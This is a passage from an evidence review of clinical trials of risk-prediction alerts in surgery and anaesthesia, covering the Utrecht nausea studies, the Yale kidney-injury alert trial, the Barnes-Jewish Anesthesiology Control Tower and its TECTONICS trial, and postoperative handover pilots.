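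Timing limits what the recipient can do. The Yale system enrolled patients a median of only half an hour after they met the criteria, but the injury had already happened by then. A prediction can arrive earlier, but if it arrives too early, the clinician may have to remember it until there is something to do. Timing was easier for an alert for nausea, because the anaesthetist can give preventive drugs during the operation and the software can show the risk on the screen the anaesthetist is already using.

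### Showing a risk or recommending a treatment

Two studies of that nausea model provide the best available comparison between showing clinicians a risk and telling them what to do about it. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) looks back on both studies, which took place at the University Medical Center Utrecht in the Netherlands. The model estimates the risk of nausea or vomiting after surgery from seven facts, such as age, sex, smoking and a history of travel sickness. Most are known before surgery, and none comes from the monitors. The model's AUROC was only 0.68, but its predictions were well calibrated after the team adjusted it to the hospital's patients.

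The first study was a randomised trial from 2006 to 2007. The team randomly assigned anaesthetists, not patients, to see the predictions or work as usual, so that nobody would carry what they learned from one group of patients to the other. Anaesthetists who received predictions saw each patient's percentage risk on screen throughout the operation, with no advice on treatment. They also attended teaching sessions and, after a year, received figures on how many of their own patients had felt sick.

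The second study added a recommendation on preventive treatment to the risk percentage and compared patients treated before and after the change (*Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model*, 2015).

| | Risk alone | Risk with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised trial; analysis of 57 anaesthetists and 11,613 patients | Before-and-after study of 1,483 inpatients |
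| Preventive treatments | About 0.75 per patient, against 0.66 with usual care | 0.5 more per patient at higher risk |
| Odds ratio for nausea or vomiting (95% confidence interval) | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.10) | 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) |
| Odds ratio in high-risk patients | No clear difference from the overall result | 0.45 (0.28 to 0.72) |

Anaesthetists who saw the risk gave preventive treatment at twice the usual rate in the trial's adjusted analysis, yet 41% of their patients felt sick, against 43% in the other group. The raw counts largely explain why this difference was so small. Anaesthetists gave more treatment to high-risk patients and slightly less to low-risk ones, so the average rose by only about 0.09 treatments per patient. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that each drug would reduce the risk by a quarter. On that assumption, such a small increase should lower the rate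 of nausea by about one percentage point, but the trial was designed to detect a fall of ten.

The result for the highest-risk tenth of patients is harder to explain. Their average rose from about 1.0 to 1.5 treatments, which should have cut nausea from 69% to around 60%, but the actual figure was 68%. The drugs may work less well in ordinary patients than in the selected groups who take part in drug trials. Chance could also account for some of the shortfall, since each group had only a few hundred patients.

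Interviews with eight of the anaesthetists suggest why they did not respond more strongly (Kappen, van Loon and colleagues, 2016, *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice*). They saw nausea as a side effect of anaesthesia and had more serious complications to worry about. They usually decided by intuition whether to give preventive drugs. Those who had seen the percentages said they used them but could not explain how. They also had to weigh the drugs' side effects without help from the model. This group expected to follow a recommendation if the software gave one, while the other group thought a recommendation would add little.

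A recommendation such as "give two drugs" removes the step that the anaesthetists found difficult, which was deciding whether a prediction such as 55% is high and how many drugs it justifies. They only have to accept or reject the recommendation.

The evidence that this caused the improvement is only suggestive, because the second study had no randomised comparison group. Of its 42 senior anaesthetists, 34 had also taken part in the first trial and received its results, which may have made them readier to prescribe. Kappen and colleagues acknowledge this but think the recommendation was the likely cause, because both prescribing and nausea changed most in the patients at highest risk. That pattern supports their explanation, but it would also appear if anaesthetists had become more willing to treat high-risk patients after learning that the first trial had failed.

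Nausea is also unusually well suited to alerts. The drugs are quick to give, and the person who sees the alert can give them. Treating someone who would not have felt sick does little harm, so false alarms matter less. Even so, according to the 2015 paper, a hospital that wanted to eliminate nausea would have to recommend drugs at lower predicted risks and accept more drug use overall. A recommendation to cancel an operation or book an intensive care bed would need a much more accurate prediction.

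### Alerts during the operation

Anaesthetists already deal with many alarms, so another alert has to add something they don't know or can't easily work out. One candidate was the "triple low", a combination of low blood pressure, a low dose of anaesthetic gas and low brain activity on a monitor. Patients who reach this state are more likely to die in the following months. A low dose of anaesthetic should not depress brain activity this much, which suggests that the combination may identify people who are unusually sensitive to it.

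Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic reported a randomised trial of triple-low alerts in 2019. The software used live intraoperative data to detect triple lows in 7,569 patients and randomly assigned each patient, in real time, to have an alert sent to the anaesthetist or not. The alert included a suggestion to consider supporting the patient's circulation. Within 90 days, 8.3% of patients in the alert group and 7.3% in the other group had died. The hazard ratio was 1.14 (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.35), which gives no sign of benefit and does not rule out some harm.

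The alerts hardly changed treatment. Anaesthetists raised the blood pressure with drugs or reduced the anaesthetic in 51% of patients with alerts and 47% of those without. When there was no alert, they were evidently responding to the same readings on their ordinary monitors.

More responses might not have helped, because patients whose anaesthetists responded did no better than those whose anaesthetists did not. The triple low may be mainly a sign of frailty, in which case correcting the readings would not remove the cause of the danger. A trial of 20,239 patients found the same problem with a simpler "double low" alert, for low blood pressure and low brain activity. Patients who spent more than an hour in that state were about twice as likely to die, even after adjustment for age, other illnesses and events around the operation, but the alerts did not reduce deaths.

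An alert can also repeat something the anaesthetist already knows. OR Manager summarises a trial that randomly assigned 1,598 patients to an extra alert for severely low blood pressure and 1,567 to no extra alert. Blood pressure returned to normal in a median of one minute in both groups. The usual response was already so fast that the extra alert could improve almost nothing.

### The kidney injury trial

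The Yale pop-up had more potential to help, because doctors on the wards often miss acute kidney injury. It detected injuries that had already begun rather than predicting them. Software randomly assigned each patient's alerts to be shown to clinicians or hidden. About three quarters of the patients were on medical services, but Wilson and colleagues found broadly similar effects in medical and surgical patients.

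Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had worsening AKI, needed dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% in the usual-care group (relative risk 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13). Clinicians noticed the alerts. They recorded AKI on the problem list for 70% of patients with alerts and 63% of those without, and ordered intravenous fluids within a day for 38.4% and 34.8%, respectively. But they consulted kidney specialists equally often in both groups, and testing rates differed by only about two percentage points.

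The deaths were distributed very unevenly between hospitals.

| Hospitals | Deaths with alerts | Deaths with usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two non-teaching | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |
| Four teaching | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) | Close to 1 |

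The independent board that monitored safety during the trial saw results only for all hospitals combined, so it could not see an excess of about 27 deaths at two small hospitals. The ethics committees had waived patients' consent because they assumed that an informational alert carried minimal risk, which Wilson and colleagues say proved incorrect.

### Chance or changed care

Wilson and colleagues think chance is unlikely to explain the excess deaths in the alert group at the non-teaching hospitals. They cite the p-value of 0.003 and note that differences between the patients did not account for the excess, although adjusting for them reduced the relative risk to 1.58. In the two years before the trial, 8.6% of similar patients at these hospitals had died within 14 days, the same as in the usual-care group. This rules out good luck in the usual-care group as the sole explanation for the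 difference, but the alert group may still have had bad luck.

The p-value also overstates the evidence, because the researchers grouped the hospitals by teaching status only after seeing the results. Six hospitals can be divided into two groups in 31 ways, and some of those divisions will look striking by chance. The researchers had planned to compare all six hospitals, and added a formal test for differences before the alerts started at either non-teaching hospital. That test avoids the grouping problem, and for deaths it gave a borderline p-value of 0.05.

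At the four teaching hospitals, the alert group had about 27 fewer deaths than the usual-care death rate would predict, almost exactly offsetting the excess at the other two hospitals. The statistical evidence for this apparent benefit is weaker than the evidence for harm, because a similar number of deaths is spread over a larger group of patients. Still, if the alerts caused the excess deaths at two hospitals, they may also have saved a similar number of patients at the other four. Chance variation could produce both patterns even if the alerts had no effect on deaths.

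If the alerts did cause the deaths, they must have done so by changing care, so the researchers looked for changes that could explain the excess. They suspected that extra fluid had overloaded patients' hearts and lungs, but neither fluid orders nor signs of overload, such as breathing rate and oxygen levels, explained it. Drugs, specialist consultations, the type of clinician who received the alert and the number of other alerts didn't explain it either. The rise in fluid orders also seems too small. It was less than four percentage points across the whole trial, while deaths at the two non-teaching hospitals rose by seven. Unless fluid orders rose much more at those hospitals, the extra fluid could not account for all the excess deaths, even if every additional patient who received it had died of it.

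Other explanations are possible, but nobody measured them. The alerts may have distracted doctors from a more urgent problem, or made them feel they had to act. Large teaching hospitals may have more staff who can catch a wrong dose or an unnecessary treatment before it does harm.

Other trials are not conclusive, but they make it unlikely that alerts generally increase deaths. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review of kidney alerts, describes the first randomised trial, in which outcomes were the same for 1,201 patients with alerts and 1,192 without. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* notes that in the same trial, patients on surgical wards received more dialysis when their doctors got alerts. The second trial's warning sign was in a different subgroup and a different outcome, as one would expect if at least some of these signals were due to chance.

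Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. They found no clear difference in deaths between patients treated with and without alerts (relative risk 0.96, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 1.03). About 68 patients per 1,000 received dialysis with alerts, compared with 59 without, though they rated that evidence as very low certainty. More dialysis could mean that doctors recognised patients who needed it, or that they treated some who would have recovered without it.

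Chance seems the more likely explanation for much of the excess in deaths at the two hospitals, but the evidence is too weak to rule out harm. A hospital that introduces a similar alert should count deaths separately at each site from the start.

More specific alerts have had somewhat better results. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, kidney injury was less likely to worsen when the alert came with treatment advice or a care bundle, a fixed set of measures for patients at risk (relative risk 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.77 to 0.93). Deaths did not fall. *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* (Zoler, 2022) reports a later randomised trial by Wilson's group in more than 5,000 patients who had AKI and were taking a drug that could make it worse. As in Utrecht, clinicians could take a specific action straight away. The alerts led them to stop more of these drugs, and outcomes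 improved in one subgroup.

### Alert fatigue and distraction

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after receiving many that were not useful. When only one flag in 17 is correct, ignoring flags is understandable, but clinicians who do so will also miss the correct one. Low response rates do not prove alert fatigue, though. UCLA's anaesthetists may never have opened the list, and Cleveland's may have read the alert and judged that the patient needed nothing. To distinguish these explanations, a hospital would have to record whether someone saw each alert, whether they agreed with it and what they did next.

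The usual remedy is to send fewer alerts, by raising the threshold or silencing repeats, but either change can leave a clinician without a needed warning. The stricter threshold in the example above misses seven deaths instead of three. A 48-hour silence like Yale's suits a clinician who has already made a plan, but it could also hide a second deterioration from one who dismissed the first alert in a hurry.

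In the operating room, an alert can also interrupt someone at a dangerous moment. In *The SMART-OR Framework for Implementing Artificial Intelligence in the Operating Room*, Lia, Kewalramani and colleagues interviewed surgeons, nurses, trainees and engineers about software that marks safe and unsafe areas on the video during gallbladder surgery. Some surgeons liked the idea of a warning that would make them slow down during a routine case. Others feared that irrelevant information would distract them more often than it helped. They also disagreed about whether the display should always be on or appear only near a danger zone.

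These are opinions about an image-guidance tool, and the study did not measure distraction. The concern probably applies even more to risk scores, which seldom need the surgeon's immediate attention, unlike a warning about where to cut. Some hospitals have tried having a clinician outside the room screen alerts first, and *Effect of telemedicine support for intraoperative anaesthesia care* (2025) reports one such trial.

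### Effects on other patients

False alerts take staff time and may lead to unnecessary tests. The extra testing in the Yale trial was a small burden, at about two urine tests and two blood tests per 100 patients. Ordering a heart scan for everyone flagged would be a much larger one. With UCLA's figures, it would mean 261 scans per 1,000 inpatients, 246 of them for people who would have survived anyway. Some of those people might still benefit, since a scan can reveal a treatable problem. Others would have their operation delayed or go on to further tests because of a harmless finding.

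Doctors may make time for flagged patients by spending less on patients without a flag. Trials like Yale's are poorly suited to detecting this because the same doctors looked after patients in both groups. If alerts drew their attention away from the usual-care patients, those patients would do worse and the alerts would look better than they were. Doctors may also learn from the alerts and then treat everyone better, which would make the alerts look less effective than they were. Wilson and colleagues looked for a change in the alerts' effect over time, which this learning might cause, and found none. Assigning whole hospitals or wards to use the alerts or not would capture both effects but would need many more patients.

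The absence of a flag can also falsely reassure staff. In the UCLA example, the model leaves 739 of the 1,000 patients unflagged, and about three of them die. Their average risk of death is low, around 0.4%, but a nurse who takes the missing flag to mean "safe" may be slower to react when one of them deteriorates. A surgeon interviewed by Lia and colleagues similarly worried that the software might wrongly show an area as safe, leading the surgeon to injure the bile duct.

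The absence of a flag is also informative only about the outcome that the model predicts. At UCLA, 10.7% of operations during the live period led to acute kidney injury, about six times the share that ended in death. A patient with a low predicted risk of death may still be at high risk of kidney injury, and the screen is blank whether the software calculated a low risk of kidney injury or was never designed to predict it.

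## Remote teams that screen alerts during surgery and at handover

Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis set up the Anesthesiology Control Tower to protect anaesthetists from irrelevant alerts. Colleagues outside the operating room read the alerts first and passed on only those that seemed important. Perioperative ORACLE took place within this service, and researchers tested the service itself in two randomised trials, the larger of which covered almost 72,000 operations.

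### Why the hospital built a control tower

Murray-Torres, Casarella and colleagues (2019) write in *Anesthesiology Control Tower—Feasibility Assessment to Support Translation* that an anaesthetist may face an alarm as often as every three minutes, and more often while putting a patient to sleep or waking them. Most alarms seem irrelevant, but a few need an immediate response. At Barnes-Jewish, a senior anaesthetist usually supervised three nurse anaesthetists or two doctors in training in different rooms, and so could not watch every patient at once.

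Michael Avidan, who led the project, took the idea from aviation, according to *The Anesthesiology Control Tower*, a summary by AHRQ, the US agency that funded the early work. Air traffic controllers watch many aircraft and warn pilots of danger, but the pilots still fly the planes. Intensive care provided a closer precedent, with remote teams supporting bedside staff in nearly 20% of US hospitals that have intensive care beds. Observational studies have repeatedly linked these teams to better outcomes, but two recent randomised trials found no effect.

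### How the tower worked

The tower relied on AlertWatch, commercial software that combines live readings from the operating room monitors with the anaesthetic record, blood results and medical history. *Design of a Novel Multifunction Decision Support Display for Anesthesia Care* (Tremper, Mace and colleagues, 2018) describes a screen with icons for the patient's organs, which are coloured green, yellow or red depending on how far readings are from the normal range. An orange outline marks an existing illness or risk factor. The software also produces text alerts from fixed rules.

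Tremper and colleagues counted 5,970 of these alerts, an average of 3.4 per operation. About a quarter were about documentation or billing. Of the 314 most urgent, 303 were for very low blood pressure that had lasted more than ten minutes.

The St Louis team adapted the software to show all current operations on one dashboard. Tower staff could also open the EHR and a separate web application with machine learning predictions of complications, the same application that ORACLE tested. In ORACLE, those predictions used only preoperative data, so they reflected the patient's condition before surgery, while the alerts came from the live feed. The team had also built models that used intraoperative data. Avidan's final report on the early grant, *Anesthesiology Control Tower*, gives their AUROCs as 0.91 for death, 0.82 for kidney injury and 0.72 for respiratory failure.

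A senior anaesthetist and a research coordinator could run the tower, and up to three other people sometimes joined them. One of their two main jobs was to review the anaesthetic plans of patients who seemed to be at high risk and send the operating room a summary of precautions and relevant hospital protocols. The other was to check each AlertWatch alert and either silence it or contact the operating room by secure message or phone. The anaesthetist in the room decided what to do.

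Much of the early work aimed to make the alerts worth reading. Avidan reports that 15 anaesthetists found 155 usability problems in short test sessions and that the team revised the software seven times. The share of alerts that testers considered significant or possibly significant rose from 27% to between 56% and 73%.

In day-long tests, each anaesthetist in the tower still evaluated an average of 176 alerts from about 55 patients. Over a nine-hour day, that is roughly one alert every three minutes, about the rate at which anaesthetists already faced alarms in the operating room. The tower moved much of the work of sorting alerts to someone who was not also looking after a patient.

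Avidan's team also interviewed ten clinicians who would receive the messages. Some thought the tower might limit their autonomy or duplicate care they were already giving, and others worried about messages arriving at a bad moment. All ten could name a situation in which the tower would help, such as when one anaesthetist is covering several busy rooms.

### The TECTONICS trial

TECTONICS tested whether the tower improved patients' outcomes. King, Fritz and colleagues (2024) describe the methods in the preprint of *Effect of Telemedicine Support for Intraoperative Anaesthesia Care on Postoperative Outcomes*. Every midnight from July 2019 to January 2023, software randomly assigned each of the hospital's 59 participating operating rooms to tower support or usual care for the next day. All adults who had surgery, including emergency surgery, in those rooms during weekday working hours took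 part, except when a staff shortage had closed the tower.

Tower staff could see patients in both groups, but they contacted the operating room about a usual-care patient only if that patient might be in immediate danger, for example because the anaesthetic gas was not reaching them. Clinicians in the operating room did not know which group a patient was in unless the tower contacted them.

King and colleagues (2025) report the trial's four main outcomes in the published version. The number of patients counted differs between outcomes because some patients had no measurement or already had the condition before surgery. Only two of the hospital's intensive care units routinely tested for delirium, so the delirium result covers about 11% of patients.

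| Outcome | Tower support | Usual care | Relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within 30 days | 630 of 35,302 (1.8%) | 649 of 36,625 (1.8%) | 1.01 (0.87 to 1.16) |
| Respiratory failure | 1,071 of 33,996 (3.2%) | 1,130 of 35,236 (3.2%) | 0.98 (0.88 to 1.09) |
| Acute kidney injury | 2,316 of 33,251 (7.0%) | 2,432 of 34,441 (7.1%) | 0.99 (0.92 to 1.06) |
| Delirium in intensive care | 1,264 of 3,873 (32.6%) | 1,298 of 4,044 (32.1%) | 1.02 (0.94 to 1.10) |

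The tower had no detectable effect on any of them, nor did it measurably change care during the operation. For example, 78.6% of patients in the support group and 78.1% in the other group had a normal body temperature, and 95.1% and 95.4% received repeat antibiotics on time.

### Why the tower made so little difference

Most patients in the support group received the same care as they would have without a tower. The table shows the number per 1,000 of these patients at each step, calculated from percentages in the preprint. The percentages exclude periods when a database fault destroyed the tower's logs.

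| Step | Patients per 1,000 in the support group |
|---|---|
| Tower reviewed the anaesthetic plan | 342 |
| Tower sent recommendations after the review | 267 |
| Tower contacted the operating room about an alert | 65 |
| The recommendation was one that staff could act on | About 45 |
| Staff followed the recommendation | About 33 |

The last two rows are estimates. The researchers checked a random sample of the cases in which the tower had contacted the operating room. They judged the recommendations actionable in 69% of these cases (95% confidence interval 60% to 78%) and found that staff had followed them in 51% (41% to 61%). Applying those percentages to the 65 patients gives 45 and 33. The researchers did not measure how often staff changed their plans after a case review, so the number of patients whose care changed was probably higher than 33.

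The alerts could have had only a small effect on the overall death rate. Suppose those 33 patients were three times as likely to die as the average patient, so that about 1.8 of them would die without help. If following the recommendation prevented a third of those deaths, which would be a large effect for a phone call, the tower would save 0.6 lives per 1,000 patients and reduce overall deaths by about 3%. The trial could not have detected an effect that small.

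The tower required considerable labour, with a senior anaesthetist and a coordinator on duty throughout. On days with complete logs, it contacted operating rooms about alerts for fewer than three patients a day on average, and staff followed the advice after about half of those contacts. However, the anaesthetist and coordinator spent much of their time on case reviews, which produced far more messages than the alerts did.

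King and colleagues also note that the most common alerts were on topics only weakly related to the outcomes of death, respiratory failure, kidney injury and delirium. In the earlier pilot trial, drugs to prevent nausea were among the most frequent topics. Such alerts may benefit patients, but they will not prevent admission to intensive care.

The two groups also shared staff, as in the Yale trial. An anaesthetist could supervise one room with tower support and another without it on the same day. If the tower team reminded her on Monday to check a diabetic patient's blood sugar, and she remembered to check it for a usual-care patient on Tuesday, the trial would record no difference between them. Staff also knew that the tower team was watching every room, which may have made them more careful with all patients.

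For ethical reasons, the tower's staff passed on the most urgent warnings in both trial groups. They contacted operating rooms about alerts for 238 usual-care patients, or 0.7%. These few patients included some for whom a warning was most likely to prevent serious harm, but the trial could not measure how much those warnings helped because staff did not withhold them from either group.

Outcomes at Barnes-Jewish may also have been hard to improve. Its senior anaesthetists each supervised relatively few operating rooms and usually specialised in particular kinds of surgery. A heart surgery specialist will seldom learn anything new when the tower reminds them of the usual precautions. About 90% of patients had already visited a clinic where staff assessed and planned for their risks. The trial also ran only during working hours, when the hospital had the most staff.

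### What the trial rules out

For kidney injury, the trial rules out a large benefit from adding this service at this hospital. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from six fewer cases per 1,000 patients to four more. For delirium in intensive care, the interval runs from 20 fewer cases per 1,000 to 32 more, and more than 300 per 1,000 of these patients had delirium.

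The result for deaths is less conclusive because deaths were rarer. The interval runs from two fewer deaths per 1,000 patients to three more. Two fewer per 1,000 would have meant about 70 fewer deaths in the support group, which most hospitals would think worth the cost of a tower. The death rates were almost identical, so the trial gives no sign of such a benefit, but it does not rule out either that benefit or a small amount of harm.

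These limits apply only to the difference between rooms with and without support, so they don't cover any improvement that staff carried into both groups. King and colleagues plan to look for such an improvement by examining what happened after the study ended. A trial that assigned whole hospitals to have a tower or not would avoid this problem.

TECTONICS also tested the entire service, so its result is very weak evidence about the machine learning models on their own. Tower staff used the models, AlertWatch's complexity score and their own judgement to decide which patients to review. For a prediction to affect a patient's outcome, someone had to notice it, find something worth recommending and persuade a busy colleague to do it. Even a perfect model could have made no difference if any of those steps failed. If the tower had saved lives, the trial still could not have shown that the models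 were responsible, because the alerts and the extra senior anaesthetist might have been enough.

ORACLE did test the predictions separately, and it found no significant improvement in tower clinicians' judgement. Together, the two trials make it unlikely that these predictions had a large effect in this service. They don't show whether a better model could help a tower choose which patients to review. That choice matters because only about a third of cases were reviewed, but a better choice would help only if the tower then had something useful to recommend.

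### The pilot trial

ACTFAST-3, the pilot for TECTONICS, had already suggested that clinicians in the tower did not contact operating rooms often enough to change much. *An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures* (King, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) reports the pilot, which randomised operating rooms in the same way between April 2017 and June 2019 and analysed data from 26,254 patients. The clinicians in the tower used live data and AlertWatch's rules but did not yet have the machine learning display.

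The main outcomes were measures of care that a timely message should be able to improve. At the end of surgery, 66.4% of patients in the support group and 66.7% in the control group had a body temperature above 36 °C. Among patients with diabetes, 85.8% in each group had acceptable blood sugar on arrival in the recovery room.

The tower improved only blood sugar testing during surgery. Staff tested appropriately in 68.7% of the patients with diabetes who needed it, against 63.8% with usual care. But they were no more likely to give insulin according to the guidelines when blood sugar was high (64.0% against 66.8%), so the extra testing would not be expected to lower blood sugar.

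Tower staff contacted the operating room for 12.6% of patients in the support group and believed they had changed the care of 4.6%. The second figure is self-reported and may be too high.

The pilot shows how easily the number of alerts can exceed a remote team's capacity to screen them. Halfway through, the hospital changed its record system to Epic, and wider alert definitions and more frequent data updates raised the number of alerts from 18,769 to 107,376, although the second period had only about a fifth more patients. The share of rooms that the tower contacted fell from 15.1% to 10.6%. Staff were also spending more time on case reviews by then, so the extra alerts may not be the only reason for the fall.

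In the pilot, 1.5% of patients in the support group died within 30 days, compared with 1.8% in the control group (rate ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.11). TECTONICS, with almost three times as many patients, found no such difference, so the pilot's result was probably due to chance. In the pilot, 4.5% of patients in the support group were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 3.8% in the control group (rate ratio 1.17, 1.00 to 1.37), but this difference was not significant after the team allowed for the number of outcomes tested. TECTONICS did not list readmission among its outcomes, so it does not help show whether the difference was real.

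Of the published trial's two main and eight secondary measures, only the frequency of glucose measurement improved significantly. The trial does not support AHRQ's summary of the early work, which says that the tower improved compliance with standards of care and measures such as control of blood pressure, temperature or glucose. Avidan's final report made no claim about the trial's results because the team had not finished analysing the data.

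### An earlier study of AlertWatch

The tower's developers had some reason to expect better results. HealthDay's *Intra-op decision support system improves process measures* (2018) reports a study by Sachin Kheterpal and colleagues in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which anaesthetists used AlertWatch themselves in the operating room. The researchers used six years of past records to compare 7,954 operations in which AlertWatch was open at least 75% of the time with about 11,000 in which staff used it less, and with others from before the hospital had it.

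Several measures of care were better when anaesthetists used the software. They gave slightly less intravenous fluid (5.88 ml per kilogram per hour, compared with 6.17 without it) and set the ventilator to deliver large breaths, which can injure the lungs, in 28% of operations instead of 37%. Average charges were also lower ($65,770 compared with $69,373), but patients' outcomes did not differ significantly.

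Nobody randomly assigned anaesthetists to use AlertWatch, and those who kept it open for most of an operation may have been more careful to begin with. Ventilator practice may also have improved since the earlier years for other reasons. One of the study's authors had financial ties to the company that makes the software.

Some improvements were also very small. The review *Human-centered visualization technologies for patient monitoring are the future* lists low blood pressure among the measures that improved significantly, but its median duration was one minute in both groups. With so many operations, a statistical test can detect differences too small to matter to a patient.

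King and colleagues found the contrast with TECTONICS surprising, because the tower passed on AlertWatch's most serious alerts and few anaesthetists at Barnes-Jewish used the software on their own. Part of the explanation may be that care in St Louis had less room to improve. In the pilot trial, 93% of control patients already had suitable ventilator settings. The two studies do not define that measure identically, but it is hard to reduce large breaths much further when so few patients receive them. A screen may also work better when the person treating the patient can look at it throughout the operation than when a colleague elsewhere looks at it and occasionally sends a message.

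### What nurses wanted at handover

After surgery, responsibility for the patient passes to people who did not see the operation. At Barnes-Jewish, the surgeon, the operating room nurse and the anaesthetist each give a report to a recovery room nurse, who later hands the patient over to a ward nurse, often by phone. The patient may be too drowsy or confused to supply anything the reports leave out.

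*Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs* (King, Shambe and Abraham, 2023) reports interviews with seven recovery room nurses and four ward nurses about these handovers. The nurses valued being told what might go wrong and what to do about it, but they often received a list of facts with no explanation of why the facts mattered. For example, a nurse might hear that a patient lost 900 ml of blood and needed drugs to keep the blood pressure up, but not that both raise the risk of kidney injury or how closely to watch the urine output.

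Almost all the nurses said that if software identified a high risk of a complication, they would discuss it at handover and ask follow-up questions. They might also learn from a high score that a known illness was more severe than they had assumed. Some thought a high score would make them more willing to call the doctor or nurse practitioner in charge on the ward, because they could point to a number as well as a general sense that something was wrong. The nurses could also take steps themselves to prevent falls, delirium or pneumonia, so they might have had more use for a prediction than the anaesthetists who received UCLA's list.

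The nurses disagreed about how to present the risk. Some wanted a percentage, while others preferred a comparison with other patients, a chart or a label of high, medium or low. They also looked for information in different parts of the EHR, so no single location would suit everyone. Several said that alerts already caused alarm fatigue and that they would probably ignore new ones that weren't especially useful.

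These were predictions about their own behaviour, from 11 people at one hospital, many of whom had never used such a tool.

### The ODIN pilot

The St Louis researchers then tried giving recovery room and ward staff a "report card" that summarised each patient's risks of complications, using preoperative and intraoperative data. The card was meant to make operating room data useful to staff who rarely see them and are not trained to interpret them. The researchers had also noticed that once someone clearly named a major risk, staff tended to keep mentioning it at later handovers, along with the plan for dealing with it.

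The ODIN pilot enrolled 222 patients who were due to go to an ordinary ward after surgery. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the registry entry, *Pilot Study for Postoperative Machine Learning*, the researchers intended to build the report card into the recovery nurses' handover screen, but the hospital's priorities changed and it never switched that feature on. They planned instead to send the card to staff through notifications in the record, messages to mobile devices and printed copies.

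The researchers also changed the study design. They first planned to compare handovers before and after the card's introduction, but during the first weeks they found that their research assistants judged the content of handovers too differently for the comparison to be reliable. They switched to turning the card on some days and off on others, with two days on for every day off. Staff shortages then stopped enrolment until October 2022, and again in January and February 2023.

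MedPath's *Pilot Study for Postoperative Machine Learning* lists the main outcome as the receiving nurse's rating of the handover on a five-point scale from "not at all effective" to "extremely effective". Research assistants also recorded whether staff discussed the risks on the report card and whether they talked about expected problems. Neither copy of the registry entry gives outcome figures, so the pilot's records don't show whether the cards improved handovers.

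Even a good result would have needed careful interpretation. The nurses knew whether they had received a card, which could have influenced their ratings. Staff who read a card that mentions kidney injury are also more likely to discuss it, whether or not the patient benefits. The pilot was designed to study communication and was far too small to show an effect on complications.

### The trial that enrolled nobody

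A larger trial, ODIN-Report, would have measured complications. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Telemedicine Notifications With Machine Learning for Postoperative Care (ODIN-Report)* describes a plan to enrol 3,375 patients from the support group of TECTONICS. Near the end of each operation, software would have calculated the patient's risk of death. Patients would have been eligible if their risk was in the top 15% for the recovery room and they had no planned intensive care admission.

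The researchers would have randomly assigned these patients to three equal groups. For the first group, tower staff would not contact the recovery room or ward unless safety required it. For the second, they would send a short summary of the predicted risks before the patient arrived. For the third, they would send a full report card with the reasons for the predictions, the most important data and the treatments the patient was likely to need. This design could have shown whether explanations add anything to a score, which ORACLE and the other surgical studies did not resolve.

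The main outcome was an unplanned intensive care admission or death on the ward within seven days. With 1,125 patients in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect. For example, if 5% of patients without a message had this outcome, messages would have had to cut the rate to about 2.7% to give the trial an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The ODIN-Report trial was withdrawn before enrolling any patients, according to *Telemedicine Notifications With Machine Learning for Postoperative Care*, Tundra Space's copy of the ClinicalTrials.gov entry, updated in May 2026. Syfrah's copy also lists the trial as withdrawn. Neither copy gives a reason, but one possibility is a lack of eligible patients. Patients had to be taking part in TECTONICS, which stopped enrolling in January 2023, and the entry lists a 2025 start date for ODIN-Report. Nobody would have qualified unless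 the researchers had restarted TECTONICS or changed the eligibility rules.

The same university is continuing its work on handovers in a project called ECHO, which focuses on patients going directly from the operating room to intensive care. NIH RePORTER's *EnhanCed HandOffs (ECHO)* describes a plan to combine a handover report based on predicted risks with remote staff who check for errors and omissions. Every report would contain the same core information, plus details that depend on the patient's risks. The researchers chose this approach because their review of earlier studies found that fixed checklists improved handovers only temporarily. The project is funded until March 2028.

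## Programmes that pair a prediction with a planned response

In St Louis, clinicians had to decide for themselves how to respond to each prediction. Some hospitals make that decision in advance. They divide patients into risk groups and write down what each group should receive and who should provide it. Suppose a patient's predicted risk of death is 8%, which puts her in the third of four groups. Under that group's plan, the physiotherapist starts a training programme, the dietitian works to improve her nutrition and the booking office schedules the operation for three weeks later, so her surgeon doesn't have to judge whether 8% is high.

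The Utrecht nausea study also paired a prediction with a planned response, but on a small scale, because one anaesthetist could act on each treatment recommendation using one set of drugs. A care bundle that starts weeks before surgery needs staff from several professions and a budget, but it leaves time to improve the patient's condition.

Pairing a prediction with a plan also makes the results harder to interpret. If patients do better, the model may have identified the right people, or the bundle may help almost anyone who gets it. A trial can distinguish these explanations by making the same set of bundles available to all patients, then using the model's predictions to assign bundles to half of them and having surgeons choose for the rest.

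### The Danish colorectal cancer programme

Zealand University Hospital in Køge, Denmark, runs the best-known programme of this kind, AID-SURG. Its model uses only data from before the operation to estimate the risk that a patient will die within a year of planned surgery for bowel cancer. Rosen, Ose and colleagues published the programme's results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025.

Clinch and Ebbesen (2023), in *Exploring Colorectal Cancer Surgeons Experience of Their Interactions with an Artificial Intelligence*, describe how surgeons used an early version. It had no automatic feed from the patient record, so surgeons copied each patient's details into a four-step form on a separate virtual desktop. They also ticked a box to confirm that the final decision rested with the healthcare professional. The software then produced a report for the team meeting where specialists plan each patient's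 treatment. Nobody could reopen a finished report, so surgeons had to enter all the details again to get a new prediction. The thesis concludes that surgeons needed more training and information for the tool to succeed.

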